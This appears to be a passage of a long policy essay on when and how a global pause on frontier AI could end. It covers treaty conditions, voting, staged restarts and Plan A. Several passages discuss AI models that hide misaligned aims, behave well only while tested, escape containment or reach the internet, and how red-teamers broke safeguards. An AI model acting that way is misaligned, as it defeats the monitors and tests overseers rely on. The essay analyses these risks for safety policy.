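| A joint global project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
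| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left to a later body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

An agreement with no condition for resuming suits people who never want anyone to build superintelligence. Under the general law of treaties, its members could still end it by unanimous consent. A single member could also try to leave by citing a fundamental change that nobody had foreseen. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

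Everyone can tell when a fixed term has ended, but companies that expected no renewal would spend the final years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. A withdrawal clause protects sovereignty, but a government may leave for reasons unrelated to whether AI is safe.

A period without AI incidents is at best weak evidence for resuming, because it reflects only how existing models behave, and resuming would mean building stronger ones. A joint global project would remove the competition that makes companies rush, but its managers would still have to decide when to build stronger models. If the condition for resuming required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

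Preparedness includes both alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition that Finke grades High on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In one version of the condition, researchers would need to build a model with a specified level of ability and explain all its outputs using a complete list of concepts that people understand. Finke doesn't recommend any version, and he thinks none would be enough alone.

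Governments could also accept the limits now and have a new body work out the conditions later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a partial precedent. Its members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would put the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

Two of the grades are doubtful. Finke grades the precedent for "No condition" as Medium in his table but calls it low in his text. The right grade depends on what the treaty leaves out. Precedent is low for a treaty with no provision for leaving, because very few exist (his example is the UN Charter). It is high for a treaty that has a withdrawal clause but doesn't define success, which his survey found to be normal.

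Finke rates "absence of AI incidents" High for verifiability, but he gives reasons to doubt that rating himself, and Low would be fairer. It may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused some harm, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. If a treaty allowed 200 incidents a year, the world would have failed the condition if all 370 counted, but passed if deliberate misuse was excluded, which leaves 159.

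Neither correction changes Finke's recommendation, but the missing grades are a bigger problem for it. He cares most about accuracy, yet he recommends leaving the conditions to a later body, and nobody can grade that body's accuracy until it has written them.

### Five years, and then?

Finke's plan is a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members accepted the conditions, the agreement would enter its next phase. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. After extraordinary events, a member could withdraw with four months' notice.

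This would be a reasonable opening phase for a pause meant to last decades. Nobody today could write good conditions for a restart in 2050, and after five years people would have seen how the limits affect safety research. If the members then accepted strict conditions, the next phase could last as long as it took to meet them.

The plan is much worse if the members fail to agree, because the limits would then last seven years at most, and a 15-year alignment project would be less than half finished. A government that wanted to resume could let the limits expire by rejecting every proposal. Even without bad faith, agreement among 33 countries is difficult. If each had an independent 98% chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all would accept them would be 0.98³³, or about 51%. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of members decide.

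He chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took that long. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build. The members need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

But the clause would also let the United States or China leave for its own reasons, and the other would have four months to respond instead of the 12 in the MIRI draft. An outsider would threaten all the members alike, so they could raise the cap together without anyone leaving. A pause meant to last decades would be safer with an emergency procedure for raising the cap and a longer notice period for leaving.

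### What drafters and campaigners ask for

Besides the track record in alignment discussed above, Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for lifting the MIRI draft's limits: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

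The draft treaty's articles on revision and duration mention none of these conditions. Legally, the limits would last until the United States and China, which make up the Executive Council, agreed to change them. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues also foresee a less orderly ending, in which leaders must weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

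The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

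Under the Statement, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so governments could keep the ban even after both are met. Signatories describe the Statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says it is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Both readings fit the text, which doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which countries' publics have to agree.

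PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a pause of indeterminate length. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it first asks for a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, but later says it would resume once "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Its treaty proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would have an international agency approve large training runs. The proposal would allow systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed", so nobody could ever train them if alignment turned out to be unsolvable.

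Proof is a much stricter standard than consensus. Engineers broadly agree that modern airliners are safe, though nobody has proved it mathematically. PauseAI hopes that clear conditions would prevent AI from becoming a permanent taboo, but a clear condition can still be impossible to meet. Finke notes that many people who work on AI treat provably safe systems as intractable. If they are right, PauseAI's stricter wording amounts to a permanent ban, much as Matthew Barnett feared.

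The proposals also conflict over a joint AI project. Scher and colleagues treat one as a possible condition for lifting the limits. PauseAI doesn't propose putting AI development in a single organisation, because that would create a single point of failure. PauseAI would leave the question to multilateral talks once a pause is in force.

| Proposal | What has to be true | Who decides | If nobody can agree |
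|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Whatever the new organisation proposes and the members accept | The members, or a chosen group of them | Limits end after five years |
| MIRI draft | Suggested conditions, outside the treaty's articles | The United States and China | Limits stay |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Prohibition stays |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency approves each large run | Pause continues |

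### How safe is safe enough?

All four proposals require someone to judge that AI has become safe enough. Other dangerous industries have ways of judging this, but people on either side could abuse any of them.

Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI system, the main claim might be that running a certain model in a certain data centre has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. To support this, the developer would argue that the model has no hidden aims, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that it could not copy itself out of the data centre if they missed it. Reviewers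 would look for the weakest of these claims.

People who want to resume can assume that doing so is safe and then write an argument to support that conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who don't want to resume can keep asking for more evidence, since no argument rules out every possibility. A treaty could require each objector to state in advance what evidence would be enough.

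Regulators can also pay outsiders to try to break a system. Finke describes a test of safeguards that Anthropic built to stop its AI from giving dangerous answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though many got some. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people got past the safeguards on every question within five days.

For example, suppose finding a complete break takes an average of 10,000 hours of effort. The chance that 3,000 hours of testing fails to find one is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. If a million people then use the system for an hour a day and 1% of them try to break it, they put in 10,000 hours on the first day, which is the average needed to find a break.

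Governments that want to resume could hire weak testers or stop the test early. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that AI companies all pause whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. They warn that a company testing its own model may, even unintentionally, run the tests in a way that keeps the result below the danger threshold. They add that a company that has fallen behind might want a rival's model to fail so that it can catch up. A country that has fallen behind would have the same motive, and its testers could report trivial faults as serious ones or withhold real ones until the week of the vote.

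Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. This would reduce the danger of restarting after a lucky result. Testers would still have to account for the possibility that a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

A third approach is to set a numerical limit on risk. Aircraft designers have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. They can calculate this partly from how often components fail. Nobody has failure rates for superintelligence, so experts would have to estimate the risk using their judgement. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable but don't name a figure they would accept.

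Suppose the risk limit is 1% and five experts estimate a project's risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%. The project passes if the panel uses the median (0.5%) but fails if it uses the mean (4.6%). Whoever chooses the averaging method, or replaces the fifth expert, can decide the result. The members should agree on the panel, the method and the limit before they see any estimates. The limit should also cover the whole restart, because many steps that each carry a 1% risk add up to a large total risk.

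Instead of a fixed limit, Finke proposes that experts estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. The agreement would end once it no longer made catastrophe substantially less likely. (His wording reverses this condition, but his intention is clear.) The comparison accounts for the dangers of waiting, such as covert projects, but it requires two uncertain estimates instead of one.

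### Who should vote?

Requiring both the United States and China to agree to a restart is simple, and it reflects the fact that either could wreck the pause anyway. But it gives no vote to the other countries, where about four-fifths of the world's people live, and a failed restart could kill them too. Each power could also withhold its vote to win concessions. China, for example, might accept that AI had become safe but still refuse to vote for a restart until the United States lifted its controls on chip exports.

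Weighted votes would give more countries a say without giving each of them a veto. If votes were proportional to computing power, the countries with the most to gain from resuming would dominate. If they were proportional to population, India and China would together have more than a third of the votes. In the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them on its own. A pause treaty could require the consent of both leading powers and of countries with two-thirds of the world's population. That would make any restart harder, whether it was reckless or justified.

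An expert council would know more than most diplomats. If nine experts each had a 70% chance of being right and decided independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But experts who had read the same papers and relied on the same tests would share many mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to 70%. Governments would also fight over appointments, because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies or campaigned against them.

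Finke expects governments to see a council with the final word as a threat to their sovereignty. One government might worry mainly about unemployment and another about extinction, and either might be more or less cautious than the experts. He suggests the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems that governments had listed beforehand, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This is easier to accept, but researchers could solve every problem on the list and then discover that it had omitted a crucial one.

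The strongest reason to consult the public in each country is that they would bear the risk. According to Hardin, a poll released with the Statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This shows support for the scientific condition, but not how many people would vote to resume once scientists had agreed, or what majority would count as strong buy-in. The United States has never held a national referendum, and a vote in China would mostly reflect what its government wanted. Finke adds that there is little data on what people think about limiting AI outside a few countries.

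It makes sense to divide the decision. Experts are best able to estimate the risk, but they have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Governments could set the acceptable level years in advance, after citizens' assemblies and votes in parliament where those are possible. A council would then report whether the risk had fallen below that level, and both leading powers would still have to consent. They would probably insist on that veto whatever the treaty's drafters preferred.

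### When the default decides

Suppose again that the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The United States would resume once the risk is below 20%, and China once it is below 5%. (The two could easily be the other way round.) Both governments are sincere and accept the same risk estimates.

In year 5 the risk is 30%, so both think it is too early to resume. But that year they have to agree on a condition for relaxing the pause, and neither accepts the other's number.

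| If the parties disagree | Development may resume | Risk from launching then |
|---|---|---|
| Limits lapse | In year 5, or year 7 if both accept an extension | 30%, or 24% |
| Limits stay | In year 22, when China is satisfied too | 5% |

If the limits lapse, AI development can resume at a level of risk both governments consider unacceptable. Both would be better off with the two-year extension, but each might refuse it, hoping the other will give way at the last minute.

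The powers could still hold back voluntarily after a lapse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest, though there currently appears to be little room for one. But in this example, the inspections would probably end with the limits, so each government would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly training.

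If the limits stay, a pause that is still in force in year 5 has about a 47% chance of lasting until year 22, on the middle odds from earlier. Even if someone launches superintelligence as soon as the pause breaks down, the average risk at launch is about 10%, compared with 30% if the limits lapse in year 5.

That average depends on the government that is hardest to satisfy. If China decided in year 20 that it would accept only a 0.1% risk, the restart would move to year 59. Governments would also need to lower the compute cap as algorithms improved, and they could disagree about doing so. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may lower the cap in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless both powers approve it. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year and the cap stayed the same, a training run at the cap in year 22 would achieve as much as one with about 7,500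 times the compute on the day of signing. A government that wanted an early restart could get much of what it wanted by vetoing every reduction.

Raising and lowering the cap should therefore have different defaults. Raising it could require both powers to agree, while a reduction that matched measured progress in algorithms could take effect unless both rejected it. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts a ruling in a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, rejects it.

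A government that blocks a restart forever is harder to deal with. The treaty could let a large majority overrule a single objector after 30 years, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give up its veto. Either might more readily agree to state publicly at every review what evidence would change its vote.

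## How should development restart?

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to resume, and enough chips now exist for a training run 1,000 times the size of the cap. If they abolished the cap, developers could make the whole jump in one run. By comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the governments tripled the cap every year instead, the rise would take

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

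### Why small steps help

Small steps give testers a better chance of seeing trouble before it becomes serious. Suppose AI becomes dangerous somewhere in that 1,000-fold range, and each doubling is as likely as any other to contain the danger point. Suppose also that models show warning signs once they have a fifth of the dangerous amount of compute. If each step multiplies the cap by *s*, the chance that testers see such a model before anyone trains a dangerous one is

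ln 5 / ln *s*

or 100% if *s* is 5 or less. Tripling the cap therefore always gives a warning. Tenfold steps give one 70% of the time. A single 1,000-fold jump gives one 23% of the time, when the models people already have show the signs.

Better algorithms add to the effect of each increase in the compute cap. If governments lifted the restrictions on AI research on the day they first raised the cap, and algorithms went back to improving threefold a year, tripling the cap would amount to a ninefold step, and the chance of a warning would fall to 73%. Governments should therefore lift the restrictions on research later than those on compute, or count algorithmic progress as part of each step.

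Testers may also miss the warning. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo points out that a capable model with the wrong aims may realise they are wrong and hide them until it no longer has to. He expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different architecture. Six years should therefore be a minimum.

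### What to test, and when to go back

At each step, developers could train one model at the new limit in an inspected data centre and test it there for some months, while the public used the model from the step before. The tests might look like this:

| What testers check | Governments may raise the cap again if | They return to the previous limit if |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | The model's abilities match predictions that its developers filed before training | It far exceeds them in a dangerous skill |
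| Hidden aims | Independent teams can find aims that others have trained into test copies | The model has an aim that its developers missed |
| Containment | Hired attackers, with the model's help, fail to get it out | It reaches an outside system without permission |
| AI research | It speeds up research by no more than an agreed amount | Research accelerates beyond that amount |
| Inspection | Each power can account for the other's chips | Inspectors lose access or find a hidden cluster |

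Governments would have to set numerical thresholds for these conditions before the first step, and testers would need new tests for each step. OpenAI's test based on the July break-in did not stop another of its models from reaching the internet within a month of the August restart.

Lowering the cap wouldn't get rid of a model that already exists. To go back, governments would have to stop everyone from running it and lock up its weights so that neither power could use them alone. This would be much easier if no business depended on the model yet, which is a good reason to release each model one step late.

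False alarms could discredit the system and soon lead governments to ignore it. If each step involved five tests, and each test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one needless retreat over six steps would be 79%. Governments could lower that chance by halting at the first alarm and retreating only if a second team confirmed it. If the two teams' errors were independent, the chance of a needless retreat would fall to about 7%.

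Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would use similar triggers to decide whether to slow down in the first place. People who disagree about AI would choose events in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them all more open to a pause. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which quotes him, raises the question of who would make and honour such a bargain, since people have rushed past earlier red lines. A treaty could partly solve this by lowering the cap automatically after a confirmed alarm and requiring a joint decision by governments to raise it again.

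### Plan A's path to superintelligence

Plan A is the most detailed example of a staged restart, though its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo gives it four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. After a long freeze, governments could follow much the same sequence with later dates:

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What must be true first |
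|---|---|---|
| About 2029 | AI development stops temporarily | The United States and China have made a deal |
| From about 2030 | Companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling | Nearly all AI chips are in data centres that both powers can inspect |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise the ceiling together | Companies can show that their models would be safe to run even if misaligned |
| About 2035 | Capabilities stop at the level of top human experts | People can still contain AI at this level |
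| 2040 | AI gets final control over the most dangerous decisions | Governments are very certain that it is aligned |
| 2040 or later | AI systems build superintelligence | They have an alignment method that will work for superintelligence |

The first halt gives the two governments time to install the monitoring equipment, which Astral Codex Ten says would take one to two years to develop. Existing companies, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, then go back to training models. They sell these models around the world, and other countries get data centres and a share of the income in return for following the rules.

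The ceiling stops rising around 2035 because the safety case depends on keeping AI systems in data centres they can't escape from, and nobody expects that to work on a superintelligence. One author told a sceptical reader that the ceiling would have to stop at a lower level if containment began to fail earlier. The stop would also last longer if alignment took longer than expected.

In 2040, governments give AI what Scott Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. An American president would still run the country from day to day. But if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The reasoning is that once AI is trustworthy, the remaining danger comes from people who might break the deal or start a war.

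Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander says this is only for "narrative flow". If the AI systems thought they needed until 2100 to be sure of their methods, he would let them take that long.

### Objections to Plan A

**Settling disputes.** *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. This would be very valuable but would undermine safety cases, because they rely on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

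The critic thinks no government would accept those terms, because they would leave its economy open to destruction by a rival. Trade agreements have rules for settling disputes so that members don't have to fight over each one. The critic also doubts that the two powers could agree on a tie-breaking rule. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and think even the loose version is better than no deal. That reply answers someone who prefers the present race, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. Agreed defaults would help a little. For example, the 2031 method could stay banned until both regulators had approved it.

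Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms, in the hope that they will spend less on developing them if rivals can copy every advance. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that companies would still benefit from being first, and that academics work hard on research they give away. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that transparency can't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown must come from regulators. Publication also conflicts with the plan's fourth principle, since governments can't destroy a published method the way they can destroy a data centre.

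**Regulators' capacity.** Dean's concession makes the story of the Indian company and the overworked American regulator more worrying. The reader who wrote that story thinks an agency can't easily more than double in size in a year. At that rate, an agency of 200 people would have 3,200 after four years, by which time the ceiling would have risen a long way. Plan A says AI advisers and forecasters will help officials and voters make better decisions. The reader doubts that they would cure a dysfunctional bureaucracy, and officials would be relying on the same kind of system they were meant to judge. A long freeze has the advantage of giving governments decades to train regulators before the first step.

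**Surveillance.** Plan A gives governments physical access to most of what AI systems process. The critic calculates from the plan's limits that consumers would get 100,000 H100-equivalents on which nobody may store their conversations, while up to a million times as many (100 billion) would have no such protection. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian". One author answered that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without its ban on new open models, which anyone can download, and argued that every faster path leaves the public with less oversight of AI. Governments that restart after a long pause could allow more private computing and new open models from the beginning.

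One reader couldn't take seriously the idea that people could still choose whether to hand control to AI systems after millions of human-level ones had been at work for ten years. Nate Soares expects a subtler failure, in which people and AI systems working together on alignment persuade themselves of a wrong answer. He suspects the right answer will be to abandon modern methods, which nobody will want to hear. But he thinks trying Plan A might produce enough alarming evidence to make governments shut down AI development.

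Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the plan, would prefer a slower handover. Its authors say they would too, and that the stop could last indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But the deal may not last that long. If it is still in force in 2040 and has a 4.4% chance of breaking down in each later year, the middle odds used earlier, it has only a 64% chance of lasting another ten years. The authors hope that reliable lie detectors and better inspections will have made cheating much harder by then. If they haven't, governments may have to choose in 2040 between an AI they don't fully trust and a deal that could collapse.

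The authors have also conceded that they should have thought more carefully about how AI would become good at philosophy. Their epilogue relies on AI to define torture and slavery, among other things.

### Four routes

Plan A uses many supervised developers, but governments could restart in other ways.

A single international project would have no competitor, so it could stop whenever a test went badly. Having one developer would also lower the risk of a disaster. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing one, a single project would carry a 1% risk and ten independent companies nearly 10%. But whoever controlled the project would control all of the strongest AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests a multilateral project as a way to stop one country from dominating the rest, though it says some efforts of this kind could worsen an arms race. It warns that even a democracy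 could become autocratic once it no longer needs human workers or soldiers.

With many developers, no single company controls all the expert AI systems, and each company's AI can help monitor the others. But regulators have more to inspect, and more people can make a fatal mistake. That risk seems tolerable while rivals can still contain an AI that goes wrong, but less so with superintelligence, because the first failure might be irreversible. Governments could allow many developers until AI reaches the level of top experts, then combine them to build superintelligence. By then, though, a country might have a lead or a profitable industry that it didn't want to share.

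A reader of Plan A suggests restarting development with emulated people, by scanning the brains of a few wise people and running the emulations at high speed. The emulations would gradually improve themselves until they could prevent anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence. Everyone else could be uploaded later if they wished.

Emulated people would start with human motives, so nobody would have to build good values from nothing. But those values might not last. An emulated person running at 100 times human speed would live through a century each calendar year, mostly in the company of other emulations, and every improvement to the emulation could change what that person cared about. Another commenter considers emulation much riskier than most other ways to enhance human intelligence.

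Emulation could also concentrate power. A ruler could make 10,000 copies of a loyal general, or delete copies that disobeyed. Governments would need to decide beforehand who could be copied, who owned the hardware, and whether an emulated person could refuse to work. Inspectors might be able to enforce such rules at first. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a fairly simple emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Running someone 100 times faster would take about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster that size is hard to hide.

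The last option is to stop at human-level AI and never build superintelligence. People would avoid the dangers specific to superintelligence and could still get much of the benefit. Plan A predicts that AI at this level will cure many diseases. That would also weaken the case for hurrying, because in Bostrom's model better medicine makes a longer wait worthwhile. But the agreement would have to hold forever, even as algorithms improved and with billions of AI systems that could help someone break it. Whoever owned those systems would also have enormous power over people who no longer had jobs.

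If governments can't yet tell whether superintelligence would be safe, stopping at human-level AI lets them choose another route later. Stopping there would be a poor choice if they expected the agreement to break down soon, since companies would then have both expert AI and the chips to go further.

### Sharing the income

In Plan A, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a dividend tied to the amount of computing power, and this dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Paying $25,000 to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government now spends in total. The 2035 dividend is 64 times as large, although the plan limits growth to about one doubling a year. The 2035 figure probably depends more on how Plan A adjusts for falling prices than on how much more people could buy.

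The economy may not grow nearly this fast. Slower growth would let people keep their jobs longer, but it would also leave less money to share when they lost them. It therefore makes sense to set up the payments before the restart and let them grow with whatever income AI produces.

The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants taxes on automated labour, safety nets that expand automatically, and a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give citizens a direct share of the growth from AI.

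A fund can still leave people dependent on politicians. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the payment. Alaskans could at least vote him out and earn a living from work. People with no other income would be in a much weaker position, so they should own shares in the fund, and a government shouldn't be able to cancel those shares in an ordinary budget.

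Most people live outside the United States and China, so a national fund in either country would not benefit them. The treaty could guarantee every member country a fixed share of AI income, which would also give smaller countries a reason to keep the agreement going.

### Keeping power divided and decisions reversible

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers, who might refuse to cooperate, and AI could remove that check. Plan A would address this by having many companies in many countries develop AI, and by publishing the values that developers give their models so that outsiders can look for secret loyalties.

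A small difference in growth could also upset the balance between countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be more than nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all the members monitor, and limits how fast each country may expand.

The AI that guards the missiles is only as reliable as the rules about who can retrain it. A president who can retrain it alone can remove its power to refuse, but if nobody can retrain it, a flaw in its values might become permanent. A sensible compromise would be to require approval for retraining from the legislature, the courts and the other leading power, followed by a delay of perhaps a year. Governments could also let AI block a launch but not order one. That would be more consistent with the understanding Joe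 Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Before that, they could give AI authority over something less dangerous, such as a regional power grid, for two years at a time. They would need to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without AI, and have them practise doing so. Otherwise they would soon be unable to take back control, even though they had the right to.

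Private choices could be harder to undo. Wei Dai worries that religious believers will ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever, and that others will do the same to prove their loyalty. A culture could then become permanent without any government deciding it should. One commenter suggested that people should have to understand what they were giving up before making a permanent commitment, though someone would still have to judge whether they understood.

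### Dividing space

AI 2040's epilogue divides the resources of space among everyone alive. The reachable universe contains roughly 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter, or about two and a half galaxies per person. People may sell their claims for wealth on Earth. AI 2040 also discusses reserving 10% for people who behaved altruistically, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Rules would forbid slavery and torture wherever people settled.

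*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting people sell their galaxies, because those who are rich when AGI arrives could buy them up and stay richer forever. In the far future, energy may determine how long someone can live, so a person with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. The essay compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up in control. It also predicts that fear of a permanent underclass will make people race for money before AGI arrives.

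Its first remedy is to ban the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. The second is to divide only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and let later generations decide about each further shell. If matter were evenly spread, a sphere ten times as wide would contain 1,000 times as much matter, so the first division would leave nearly everything unclaimed. A reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. The author would count all the copies as one person, which is simple for exact copies but much harder for those that have lived apart for centuries.

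Both schemes need someone to enforce them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that a distant settler could break an agreement for two million years before the other party found out. It considers putting a superintelligent guard on each spacecraft, but a mistake in the guards' instructions would spread with them. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. They would certainly be worthless if the superintelligence were misaligned, so nobody should accept a higher risk of misalignment at the restart in return for a galaxy.

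Control of the solar system's resources is a more immediate problem. Forethought warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing resources that nobody yet owns. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies keep what they mine there. Before the restart, governments could agree to limit large-scale mining in space and ban launches to other stars until they have settled on rules.

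Humanity would lose very little by waiting. As the universe expands, galaxies keep moving beyond reach, but Ord estimates that only about one in five billion is lost each year. A thousand years of further debate would put about 0.00002% of them out of reach.
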